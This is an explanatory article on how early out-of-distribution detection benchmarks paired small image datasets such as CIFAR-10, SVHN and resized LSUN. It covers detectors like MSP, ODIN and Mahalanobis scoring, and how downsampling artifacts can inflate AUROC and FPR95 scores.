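# How early out-of-distribution detection benchmarks paired image datasets, and what image artifacts did to their scores

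## What is out-of-distribution detection, and how is a detector scored?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a trained machine-learning model comes from the same distribution as the model's training data. A system that can do this can withhold its answer on unfamiliar input or pass the input to a person. Researchers usually test OOD detection for image classifiers with a pair of datasets. They train a classifier on the first, called the in-distribution (ID) data, and then measure how well a detector separates new ID images from images in the second, called the OOD data. Between 2017 and 2019, the ID dataset was mostly CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, which all contain very small images. The OOD dataset was often random noise or a set of scenes or objects that researchers had cropped or shrunk to the same size.

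Detectors are needed because a classifier gives an answer even for images that belong to none of its classes. Take a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has no output for "none of these", so for a photograph of a bedroom it still returns ten probabilities that add up to 100%, the largest of which might be for "truck". Nothing in the output marks this answer as worthless. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, warned that classifiers in real use often fail silently like this. Their example was a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying with high confidence when it should flag a difficult case for a doctor. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces both the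 term "out-of-distribution detection" and the practice of reusing existing datasets as OOD data to that paper.

### Semantic shift and covariate shift

An image can differ from the training data in what it shows or in how it looks. The bedroom is an example of semantic shift because its class is absent from the training data. If a classifier trained on photographs of dogs in daylight is given one of a dog at night, this is covariate shift. The image looks different, but "dog" is still the correct class.

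In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) formally describe a dataset as a sample from a joint distribution P(X, Y), where X stands for images and Y for labels. Covariate shift changes P(X) while the labels stay the same. Semantic shift changes P(Y), which also changes P(X) because pictures of new things have new pixels. A detector that works from pixels will therefore find some difference whenever there is semantic shift, but it can also find one when there is none, because a new camera or compression setting can alter every pixel without adding a class.

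According to Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection targets semantic shift, because people expect an image classifier to handle covariate shift, for example by recognizing a dog in a photo taken at night. They make exceptions for fields such as medical imaging, where a hospital may want the system to reject anything that deviates from its training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes and considers a detector for each useful, since a system may still perform worse at night on objects from its training classes. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should get credit for detecting both.

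### From classifier to detector

A detector consists of a scoring function and a threshold. The function gives each image a score, which is higher for images that look more like ID data. The detector accepts the image as ID if the score reaches the threshold and otherwise rejects it as OOD.

The simplest score takes the classifier's own confidence. For an image x, the last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, its logit, written fᵢ(x) for class i. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

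pᵢ(x) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest of these probabilities as the score:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ(x)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the baseline against which nearly all later detectors are compared. It needs no retraining and no OOD examples.

The top probability is a poor measure of confidence because the exponential function inflates small differences between logits. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the top probability is 69%, and raising that logit to 5 lifts it to 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top probability averaged 91%. Their CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 72% on photographs from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene. Both averages overstate how far the answers can be trusted. But the CIFAR-10 test images mostly scored higher than the SUN photographs, so the scores still put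 the two sets in roughly the right order, which is all a detector needs.

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, changed the score without retraining the classifier. Their detector, ODIN, first divides every logit by a temperature T, which gives the probabilities Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T). With T = 1000, a value they used on CIFAR-10, all ten probabilities are close to 10%, and the small remaining differences depend mainly on how far the top logit is above the average of the others. ODIN then computes how the logarithm of the top probability changes with each pixel value, and shifts every value by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises that probability. The altered image is x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T)), where S is the top probability. This shift tends to raise the top probability more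 for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between their scores. ODIN runs x̃ through the network and compares its top probability, again at temperature T, with the threshold. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε separately for each OOD dataset, using 1,000 of its images that they excluded from the test.

### AUROC and FPR95

Accuracy is a bad measure for a detector. If nine images in ten are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 90% accurate while detecting no OOD images. Researchers therefore mostly report two other numbers. We can calculate both from ten invented MSP scores, five for CIFAR-10 test images and five for images of bedrooms.

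| Score | Image | Side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | ship | ID |
| 0.97 | frog | ID |
| 0.94 | horse | ID |
| 0.91 | bedroom A | OOD |
| 0.88 | truck | ID |
| 0.72 | bedroom B | OOD |
| 0.65 | bedroom C | OOD |
| 0.60 | cat | ID |
| 0.52 | bedroom D | OOD |
| 0.41 | bedroom E | OOD |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID image gets a higher score than a random OOD image. Five ID images and five bedrooms make 25 pairs. Four pairs are in the wrong order, because bedroom A scores higher than the truck, and bedrooms A, B and C score higher than the cat. The other 21 are right, so AUROC is 21/25, or 84%. Random scores would give 50% and a perfect ordering 100%. The curve plots the share of ID images accepted against the share of OOD images accepted as the threshold moves from the top of the list to the bottom, and the area under it equals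 this probability. Computing AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold.

FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, so lower is better. (FPR stands for "false positive rate", with ID as the positive class.) With only five ID images, rejecting even one would leave just 80% accepted, so the threshold has to drop to 0.60 to accept the cat. At that threshold the detector also accepts bedrooms A, B and C, which are three of the five OOD images, so FPR95 is 60%.

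Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which an AUROC between 80% and 90% counts as good. The toy detector's AUROC of 84% is in that range, even though the detector accepts three of the five bedrooms, an FPR95 of 60%. The two measures differ this much because FPR95 depends heavily on the worst-scoring ID images. If the cat had scored 0.80, only two pairs would be in the wrong order, so AUROC would rise by eight points to 92%, while FPR95 would fall by forty points to 20%.

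Published results show the same pattern. Liang and colleagues trained DenseNet, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on patches cut from TinyImageNet, a set of object photographs. MSP reached an AUROC of 95.3% and ODIN 99.1%, a gain of less than four points, while FPR95 fell from 34.7% with MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. They reported the FPR95 figures in the abstract. Their results for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on Gaussian noise are stranger. MSP had an AUROC of 84.3% but an FPR95 of 99.2%. Most ID images scored higher than the noise, but a threshold low enough to keep 95% of them also accepted nearly every noise image.

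Some papers report FPR95 in other forms. "TNR at 95% TPR" is 100% minus FPR95. "Detection error" in the ODIN paper is the average of 5% and FPR95, so it adds no information beyond FPR95. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 measures whether the classifier named the right class. If cats are ID, a cat image that the network labels "dog" with high confidence still counts as a success for the detector.

### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

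Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made both CIFAR datasets. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of its ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same size and split, but its images are divided into 100 classes, in 20 groups of five. These classes include bed, chair, couch, table and wardrobe. A photograph of a bedroom is therefore a clear example of OOD data for CIFAR-10 but a doubtful one for CIFAR-100, since it very likely contains a bed. Benchmark builders are supposed to avoid such overlap between paired datasets.

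The CIFAR images come from a much larger collection that Torralba, Fergus and Freeman built from the web and described in *80 million tiny images*. Over eight months, they queried seven image search engines with every non-abstract noun in WordNet, a lexical database of English. About 79 million images remained after they removed blank pictures and duplicates among the results for each word. Their hardware could not practically store that many at full resolution, so they shrank each picture to 32 × 32 pixels as it arrived. Every CIFAR image therefore went through the same shrinking procedure and may carry traces of it that are unrelated to what the image shows.

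Shrinking images this much does not remove all their content. Torralba and colleagues showed people small pictures of 15 kinds of scene, including bedrooms, and participants named the right kind more than 80% of the time when the pictures were in colour and 32 × 32 pixels. Only six people took part in the colour test, but the result makes it plausible that a tiny bedroom still looks like a bedroom, and so has content that a detector could recognise as unfamiliar.

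Netzer, Wang and colleagues cropped the digits in SVHN (Street View House Numbers) from Google Street View photographs of buildings for their 2011 workshop paper, *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. The set has 73,257 digits for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 somewhat easier ones for extra training. Classifiers normally use the version in which each digit sits in a square crop resized to 32 × 32 pixels. The digits were between 9 and 403 pixels high in the original photographs, with a median of 28, so more than half must have been smaller than the final picture. Netzer and colleagues had to enlarge those, whereas the CIFAR images had been shrunk. SVHN has served as ID data for a digit classifier and as OOD data for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

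### What a high score establishes

CIFAR-10 and SVHN differ in their subjects, their sources, and how their images were converted to 32 × 32 pixels. Semantic and covariate shift therefore occur together, and we can't tell from AUROC which one a detector is responding to. If every bedroom image in a test set were slightly blurrier than every CIFAR-10 image, a detector that measured only sharpness would reach an AUROC of 100%. But it would wrongly accept a sharp image of a bedroom and reject a blurry image of a dog, which is a CIFAR-10 class.

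Liang and colleagues split CIFAR-100 at random into 80 classes for training and 20 to serve as OOD data, so that both sets came from the same source. On patches cut from LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, ODIN lowered DenseNet's FPR95 from 67.1% with MSP to 20.9%. On the 20 held-out CIFAR classes, it lowered FPR95 only from 84.1% to 81.1%. Most of ODIN's advantage disappeared when the images shared a source. The shared source may explain this, but so may the similarity between classes. Held-out CIFAR classes can closely resemble trained ones, as a leopard resembles a tiger, and telling them apart is hard for any detector.

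Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) addressed this ambiguity with larger photographs in *ImageNet-OOD*. They chose OOD classes from the same source as the training classes and checked them by hand to minimise covariate shift. Newer detectors then improved very little on MSP at finding new classes, and they responded more strongly to familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. In one example, zooming a photograph of an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but sharply lowered the scores of two recent detectors. These experiments did not use the small early pairs, so they cannot show what happened there, but they make the sharpness example more plausible. A high score on a dataset pair shows that a detector separates the two datasets, but it could be responding to unfamiliar content or to how the files were prepared.

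## How were the early dataset pairs built, and why did they become standard?

Researchers made the early pairs mostly by converting existing image collections to the size a CIFAR classifier accepts. Hendrycks and Gimpel used nine image pairs in their 2016 paper on the MSP baseline. Less than a year later, Liang and colleagues tested ODIN on seven OOD sets, and other groups soon reused some or all of them.

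### The pairs in the 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST as ID data. MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They tested both CIFAR classifiers on the SUN scene photographs and on random Gaussian noise. They tested the digit classifier on five OOD sets: handwritten characters from Omniglot, printed letters from notMNIST, CIFAR-10 pictures converted to black and white, Gaussian noise and uniform noise. The only preparation they described for the photographs was resizing images when necessary.

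MSP did well on most of these pairs. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, its AUROC was 95% on SUN and 97% on Gaussian noise. With CIFAR-100, it was 91% on SUN and 88% on Gaussian noise. On the MNIST pairs, it ranged from 85% on the printed letters to 99% on uniform noise.

The same paper left no room for improvement on the MNIST pairs. Hendrycks and Gimpel built a second detector, called an abnormality module, by training extra layers to tell clean digits from digits that they had blurred, rotated or covered in noise. Its AUROC, rounded to the nearest percent, was 100% on all five pairs, although its training data included no letters or photographs. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the result as evidence that researchers could beat the baseline. It also means that a detector could solve these pairs without training on examples of unfamiliar content.

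The 2016 tests also covered text and speech. For text, Hendrycks and Gimpel sometimes held out subjects from a single collection. For example, they trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 discussion groups in the 20 Newsgroups dataset and used the other five as OOD data, and MSP reached an AUROC of 75%. With a classifier of film reviews, MSP reached 95% when the OOD data were product reviews from another dataset. The gap doesn't prove that a shared source makes detection hard, because two similar splits of Reuters news stories gave 92% and 95%. For speech, they added background noise from places such as airports and restaurants to recordings and counted the result as OOD, although the spoken words were unchanged. This is covariate shift, as described in the previous section. The first benchmark therefore already mixed new content with altered signals, and none of its image pairs used held-out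 classes from the same source.

Hendrycks and Gimpel listed the choice of standard tasks and metrics among their contributions and hoped that others would use the tasks. But they wrote that future evaluations need not use their exact datasets, and suggested that researchers pick a variety of their own.

### How Liang and colleagues made their seven sets

Liang and colleagues wrote that they followed the earlier setting, but they replaced most of the data. They kept CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the main ID datasets, moved MNIST to an appendix, and assembled these OOD sets for the CIFAR classifiers:

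| OOD set | Images | How they made it |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 10,000 | cut a random 32 × 32 patch from each test image |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 10,000 | shrank each test image to 32 × 32 |
| LSUN (crop) | 10,000 | cut a random 32 × 32 patch from each test image |
| LSUN (resize) | 10,000 | shrank each test image to 32 × 32 |
| iSUN | 8,925 | shrank every image in the collection to 32 × 32 |
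| Uniform noise | 10,000 | drew every colour value at random between 0 and 1 |
| Gaussian noise | 10,000 | drew every colour value from a bell curve, then clipped it |

TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. Its test images come from 200 classes. The LSUN test images show ten kinds of scene, including bedrooms, churches, kitchens and towers. iSUN is a subset of SUN from a project that used webcams to track where people look in a picture. None of the three was made for OOD detection.

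The crop and resize versions start from the same photographs but look very different. A patch cut from a photograph of a kitchen may show only part of a cupboard door, whereas the shrunken version still shows the whole room. Liang and colleagues wrote that they made the shrunken versions by "downsampling" the images. They did not name the interpolation method, the rule for calculating each new pixel from the old ones, although different methods produce different pixels.

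The two noise recipes are complete enough for anyone to repeat. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, each between 0 (none of that colour) and 1 (the maximum). For uniform noise, every number in that range is equally likely. For Gaussian noise, Liang and colleagues drew each value independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 1, then set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1.

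Clipping changes most of the colour values, because the bell curve is much wider than the permitted range. About 31% of the draws fall below 0 and another 31% above 1, so roughly 62% of all values end up at one of the two extremes. In nearly a quarter of the pixels (0.62³ ≈ 0.24), all three values are extreme, which makes the pixel pure black, pure white or one of six fully saturated colours. The images are covered in bright dots, unlike any photograph in CIFAR-10. Uniform noise has fewer extreme values, but in both sets each pixel is independent of its neighbours, while neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours.

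Liang and colleagues also measured how far each set of photographs was from CIFAR-100. They mainly used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is higher when images from the same set are more alike, compared pixel by pixel, than images from different sets. The cropped sets had an MMD of 0.41 and 0.43 from CIFAR-100, and the three shrunken sets only 0.09 to 0.12. They attributed the difference to crops containing only local detail, while shrunken photographs keep a global layout like that of a CIFAR image.

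The shrunken sets look like the fairer test on this measure, but a pixel-by-pixel difference depends mostly on where the large light and dark areas are. Two sets with a low MMD could therefore still differ consistently in fine texture, and a neural network could detect that.

### ODIN's results

The main results are for DenseNet. Each cell below gives two percentages, first for MSP and then for ODIN with its settings tuned to that OOD set.

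| OOD set | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet (crop) | 34.7 → 4.3 | 95.3 → 99.1 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 83.0 → 97.1 |
| TinyImageNet (resize) | 40.8 → 7.5 | 94.1 → 98.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 70.4 → 90.7 |
| LSUN (crop) | 39.3 → 8.7 | 94.8 → 98.2 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 83.7 → 96.8 |
| LSUN (resize) | 33.6 → 3.8 | 95.4 → 99.2 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 70.6 → 91.5 |
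| iSUN | 37.2 → 6.3 | 94.8 → 98.8 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 69.9 → 90.1 |
| Uniform noise | 23.5 → 0.0 | 96.5 → 99.9 | 88.3 → 0.5 | 83.2 → 99.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 97.5 → 100.0 | 95.4 → 0.2 | 81.8 → 99.6 |

With CIFAR-10 as ID data, ODIN cut the share of accepted LSUN (resize) images from about one in three to one in 26 and rejected nearly all the noise. (The baseline figures for the two kinds of noise may be swapped. One appendix table in the ODIN paper gives 23.5% for Gaussian noise and 12.3% for uniform noise, and another swaps the Wide ResNet figures in the same way.) ODIN's AUROC was at least 98% on every set, so a later detector could gain at most two points.

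CIFAR-100 was harder because its classifier has to separate 100 classes instead of ten. Its error rate on ordinary test images was 22.4%, against 4.8% for CIFAR-10. The classifier gave many ID images a low top probability, and MSP accepted more than 80% of the images in each shrunken set. ODIN still accepted 44% to 50% of them, so these shrunken sets left later detectors the most room for improvement. ODIN improved most on MSP with the noise images. At the standard threshold, MSP accepted 95.4% of the Gaussian noise images, more than of any other set, and ODIN accepted 0.2%.

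Liang and colleagues concluded that detection gets harder as the two datasets become more alike. Their CIFAR-100 results fit this, because ODIN accepted about 17% of the cropped images, which had the larger MMD, and well over twice that share of the shrunken ones. The CIFAR-10 results fit less well, because ODIN made fewer errors on LSUN (resize) than on LSUN (crop), both with DenseNet and with the larger of the paper's two Wide ResNets. The published distances are for CIFAR-100, but those for CIFAR-10 are probably similar because both datasets come from the same web collection. Something other than overall likeness apparently made the shrunken scenes easy to tell from CIFAR-10.

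ODIN's results also depended heavily on the network. The larger Wide ResNet was the better classifier, with a 3.7% error rate on CIFAR-10, yet ODIN only reduced its FPR95 on LSUN (resize) from 35.0% to 17.6%. With the smaller Wide ResNet, the design Hendrycks and Gimpel used, FPR95 fell from 54.5% to 35.1%. The figures in the ODIN paper's abstract are for DenseNet, where the method worked best.

An appendix contains results for a harder pair, with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. ODIN lowered DenseNet's FPR95 from 57.1% to 47.2% and raised its AUROC from 89.0% to 89.8%. With the roles reversed, FPR95 fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. The gains on this pair, and on the paper's split of CIFAR-100 into 80 and 20 classes, were much smaller than on the seven main sets.

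### Who reused the sets in 2018 and 2019

DeVries and Taylor (2018) reused the ODIN sets most fully. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, they tested on all seven and noted that most could be downloaded from the ODIN project's GitHub page. For ID data, they kept CIFAR-10 and replaced CIFAR-100 with SVHN. They also pooled the five sets of photographs into one, called All Images, so that a detector had to handle them all with a single threshold, as it would in real use.

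Their detector has a second output, a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, if p is the network's predicted probabilities and y the correct answer, the loss is calculated from the mixture c·p + (1 − c)·y, plus a penalty proportional to −log c. A lower c gives the network more of the correct answer as a hint but increases the penalty, so the network learns to lower c on images that it would probably get wrong. At test time the detector rejects images with a low c.

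With SVHN as ID data, there was little left to improve. MSP with DenseNet already had an AUROC of 98.6% on LSUN (resize), and learned confidence raised it to 99.7%. The cropped scenes were harder, with 93.7% for MSP and 96.6% for learned confidence. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, learned confidence reached 95.4% on LSUN (resize) with DenseNet and 97.5% with VGG, an older network design. After DeVries and Taylor added a pixel adjustment like ODIN's, learned confidence beat ODIN in five of six comparisons on the pooled set. The exception was DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, where ODIN had an FPR95 of 7.8% and learned confidence had 16.2%.

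A few months earlier, Kimin Lee and colleagues (2017) had used a smaller selection of datasets in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. Their ID datasets were SVHN and CIFAR-10, and each also served as OOD data for the other. The remaining OOD sets were shrunken TinyImageNet, shrunken LSUN and Gaussian noise with the same mean, variance and clipping as ODIN's. They changed the classifier's training by adding some OOD images to the labelled ID images, along with a loss term that pushes its predictions on the OOD images towards equal probability for every class.

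The outcome depended on which dataset supplied the OOD training images. A VGG network trained to classify SVHN digits, with CIFAR-10 images as OOD examples, separated the digits from TinyImageNet, LSUN and noise with an AUROC of 100.0%, although it had never trained on those three. When SVHN and CIFAR-10 swapped roles, the network reached 99.9% on SVHN but only 34.8% on LSUN. An AUROC below 50% means that the LSUN images tended to get higher scores than the CIFAR-10 test images. Lee and colleagues suspected that SVHN digits covered too few of the kinds of images used in the test. They got better results by having a second network generate OOD examples close to the ID data. At the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images, this raised the share of LSUN images rejected from 14.0% to 39.1%.

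The same four authors came much closer to the ceiling in their next paper. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, looked at the network's internal features instead of its final probabilities. For each class c they averaged the features of the training images to get a centre μ_c, and they calculated one covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features normally vary around those centres. An image with features f(x) gets the score

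M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The detector scores an image by the negative of its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, so images near a centre score high. It computes this score at several layers of the network and takes a weighted sum. Lee and colleagues chose the layer weights using 1,000 validation images for each dataset pair, including OOD images.

The paper used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN as ID data. Its OOD data were TinyImageNet, LSUN, and either SVHN or CIFAR-10. The paper doesn't specify the versions of TinyImageNet and LSUN by name, but they were almost certainly ODIN's resized ones. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, it reports AUROCs of 94.1% for MSP and 98.5% for ODIN on TinyImageNet, and 95.4% and 99.2% on LSUN. All four match the ODIN paper's results for the resized sets to the decimal, and none matches its results for the cropped sets.

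About a year after the ODIN paper, the Mahalanobis detector reached AUROCs close to 100% even on the hard dataset pairs. With SVHN as ID data, it scored 99.9% on both sets. With CIFAR-10, it scored between 98.8% and 99.7%, depending on the set and the network. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100 against LSUN, where DenseNet scored 70.8% with MSP, 85.5% with ODIN and 98.0% with the Mahalanobis detector.

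Part of that success depended on OOD images from the test pair. Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment without them, choosing the weights with ID images altered to fool the classifier. For DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC on LSUN stayed almost the same, at 97.9%. For ResNet, another standard network, it fell from 98.2% to 82.3%.

Yu and Aizawa (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, added unlabelled images to the training data, some ID and some OOD, without marking which were which. They trained the network to predict different class probabilities for the two kinds, and argued that a real system would have access to such a mixture.

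The table below compares AUROC on shrunken LSUN images across the papers that report it.

| Work | Network | ID data | MSP | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2017 | VGG | CIFAR-10 | 40.7 | 34.8 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2017 | VGG | SVHN | 61.8 | 100.0 |
| DeVries and Taylor | VGG | CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 97.5 |
| DeVries and Taylor | VGG | SVHN | 98.1 | 99.8 |
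| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 95.4 | 99.3 |
| Lee and colleagues, 2018 | DenseNet | SVHN | 94.1 | 99.9 |

The MSP column is mostly steady, as expected when the method is the same throughout, but the 2017 figures are far lower than the rest. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and a 13-layer VGG network, MSP had an AUROC of 40.7% in the 2017 paper and 94.0% in DeVries and Taylor's. The 2017 network was a much weaker classifier, with an accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 against about 95% for DeVries and Taylor's, which may explain part of the gap. Scores depended on how each group trained its classifier as well as on the test set, so tables that shared a test set were less comparable than they looked.

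Scores on noise were even less stable. Liang and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 12.3% for MSP on Gaussian noise, using a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10. DeVries and Taylor trained a DenseNet of the same depth and width, generated noise the same way, and got 66.1%, averaged over five runs. On LSUN (resize), the two papers' scores were only five points apart, at 33.6% and 38.6%. DeVries and Taylor masked out random patches of each training image, which may have changed how the network responds to noise.

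### Why researchers reused the pairs

The papers document some of the reasons these pairs became standard. Earlier work on spotting anomalies with deep classifiers often relied on poor or proprietary data, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and reusing existing datasets made evaluation easier. DeVries and Taylor wrote that they were replicating the two earlier papers' experiments, and they pointed readers to the ODIN download.

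AI safety was also a stated motive. Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that estimating when a model is wrong is of great concern to the field, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Liang and colleagues cited it too, for the point that a classifier should be aware of its uncertainty when it is given new kinds of input. The 2017 paper by Lee and colleagues described a security system that unlocks when it recognises a person's gaze and iris, which an attacker could get past if the network is overconfident. These concerns explain why people worked on OOD detection, but not why they tested it on shrunken photos of bedrooms, which have little to do with medical diagnosis or iris scanners.

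The other likely reasons are inferences from how the sets were made. Nobody had to label what each picture showed, because the only label needed to compute AUROC and FPR95 is which dataset an image came from. The images were already 32 × 32 pixels, so a network built for CIFAR or SVHN could take them unchanged. A set of 10,000 such images is only about 31 megabytes uncompressed, and a trained classifier can score it quickly. A group with a new detector could therefore add seven rows to its results table with little extra work and compare them with ODIN's.

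Sharing the files also removed a source of variation. A researcher working only from the written description of LSUN (resize) would have had to guess the interpolation method, and a wrong guess would have produced different pixels. Anyone who downloaded the files got the same pixels that Liang and colleagues had tested on, including any artifacts from the shrinking.

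## What does shrinking a photograph to 32 × 32 pixels do to it?

Shrinking a 256 × 256 photograph to 32 × 32 reduces it from 65,536 pixels to 1,024, so each new pixel replaces an 8 × 8 block of old ones. The software can copy one of the 64 old pixels and discard the rest, or it can average them. Both methods give a small picture of the same scene, but copying can add speckle and patterns that were not in the photograph.

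### Why fine detail has to be averaged away first

The finest stripes a row of pixels can show are alternating bright and dark pixels. After an eightfold reduction, each new pixel covers eight old ones, so the new row can't show stripes that were less than eight pixels wide in the original. The software has to blur these stripes into grey before it picks the new pixels. Otherwise they reappear as a coarser pattern that was never in the scene, which is called aliasing.

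Take a row of 64 pixels with stripes three pixels wide: three bright pixels (1), three dark ones (0), then three bright ones again. The simplest way to shrink the row to eight pixels is to keep every eighth pixel, starting with the first:

1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1

The new row has the wrong stripes. They repeat every three pixels, which corresponds to 24 pixels in the original row, where the stripes repeat every six. Three quarters of the new row is bright, compared with about half of the original.

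Averaging each block of eight old pixels gives a different row:

0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.625, 0.5

This is close to an even grey, roughly what a person would see from far away. A false pattern remains, with a quarter of the original contrast.

We can measure the roughness of each row by squaring the difference between every pixel and the next, then adding up the squares. This sum, called the row's total variation, is 4 for the copied row and about 0.20 for the averaged one, so the copied row is about twenty times as rough even though both came from the same stripes. Total variation also works as a crude out-of-distribution detector when two datasets differ in roughness.

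Most fine detail in photographs is less regular than stripes. In a shrunken picture of a tree, neighboring pixels were eight pixels apart in the original, so one may come from a sunlit leaf and the next from the shadow behind it, which produces speckle. The damage varies from one photograph to another. A clear sky, for example, looks much the same whichever method the software uses.

### Nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos

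Copying a single old pixel is called nearest-neighbour sampling. The other common methods take a weighted average of old pixels, with weights that depend on each one's distance s from the centre of the new pixel. Bilinear weights fall in a straight line, as max(1 − |s|, 0). Bicubic weights follow a smoother curve that extends twice as far and dips below zero. Lanczos weights are sinc(s) · sinc(s/n), where sinc(s) = sin(πs)/(πs) and n is usually 2 or 3. In theory, sinc alone is the ideal filter, but it extends forever, so the second factor gradually reduces it to zero at a distance of n.

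These names describe the shape of the curve, but its width matters more, as Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) explained in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*. The filter has to widen with the reduction factor, so s must be measured in pixels of the smaller image. A bilinear filter that halves a picture then gives four neighbouring pixels the weights 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. At a reduction factor of 8, it spans 16 pixels along each row.

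Many programs measure s in old pixels instead, so the filter stays the same width however much the picture shrinks. At a reduction factor of 8, a fixed-width bilinear filter averages only the two middle pixels of each eight. At odd factors, the centre of the new pixel falls exactly on an old one and all the other old pixels get a weight of zero, so bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos all give the same result as nearest-neighbour sampling.

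Here is the striped row again, shrunk in four ways. The second column counts old pixels in a full two-dimensional picture.

| Method | Old pixels used for each new one | Striped row after shrinking | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 4 |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 4 | 0, 0.5, 1, 0, 0.5, 1, 0, 0.5 | 3.25 |
| Block average | 64 | 0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.625, 0.5, 0.375, 0.625, 0.5 | 0.20 |
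| Bilinear, widened | 256 | 0.54, 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.48, 0.54 | 0.01 |

The two bilinear rows differ about 300-fold in roughness, although a researcher could accurately call both methods "bilinear". The widened filter uses more than 64 pixels because it overlaps the neighbouring blocks, and it removes nearly all of the false pattern that the block average leaves behind. Widened bicubic and Lanczos filters cover an even wider area and come closer to the ideal, because they suppress detail too fine for the new grid while preserving more of the detail that fits.

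### Which image libraries filter correctly

Parmar and his co-authors were studying generative models, networks that learn to produce realistic images. They shrank a picture of a circle by a factor of 8 with several widely used libraries. Pillow, a Python imaging library, widened its bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos filters correctly. OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch's *F.interpolate* did not, at least with their default settings, and their results looked much like nearest-neighbour sampling. TensorFlow 2 has an option for proper filtering, but it is off by default. PyTorch users can get either result, because the *Resize* function in its companion library, torchvision, uses Pillow.

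These were library versions from around 2020 and 2021, so the results don't necessarily apply to the software that people used in 2017.

To measure the effect, Parmar and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard score for generative models. It compares two sets of images by passing both through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and recording the network's internal features. If μ is the average of the features in each set and Σ their covariance matrix, then

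FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Identical sets score 0, and higher scores mean that the sets are less alike. The table gives FID for photographs of faces and for artificial faces from a generator called StyleGAN2, all shrunk from 1,024 to 299 pixels across.

| Resizing method | Real faces against the same faces shrunk with Pillow bicubic | Artificial faces against real faces shrunk with Pillow bicubic | Artificial against real faces, both shrunk with this method |
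|---|---|---|---|
| Pillow bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

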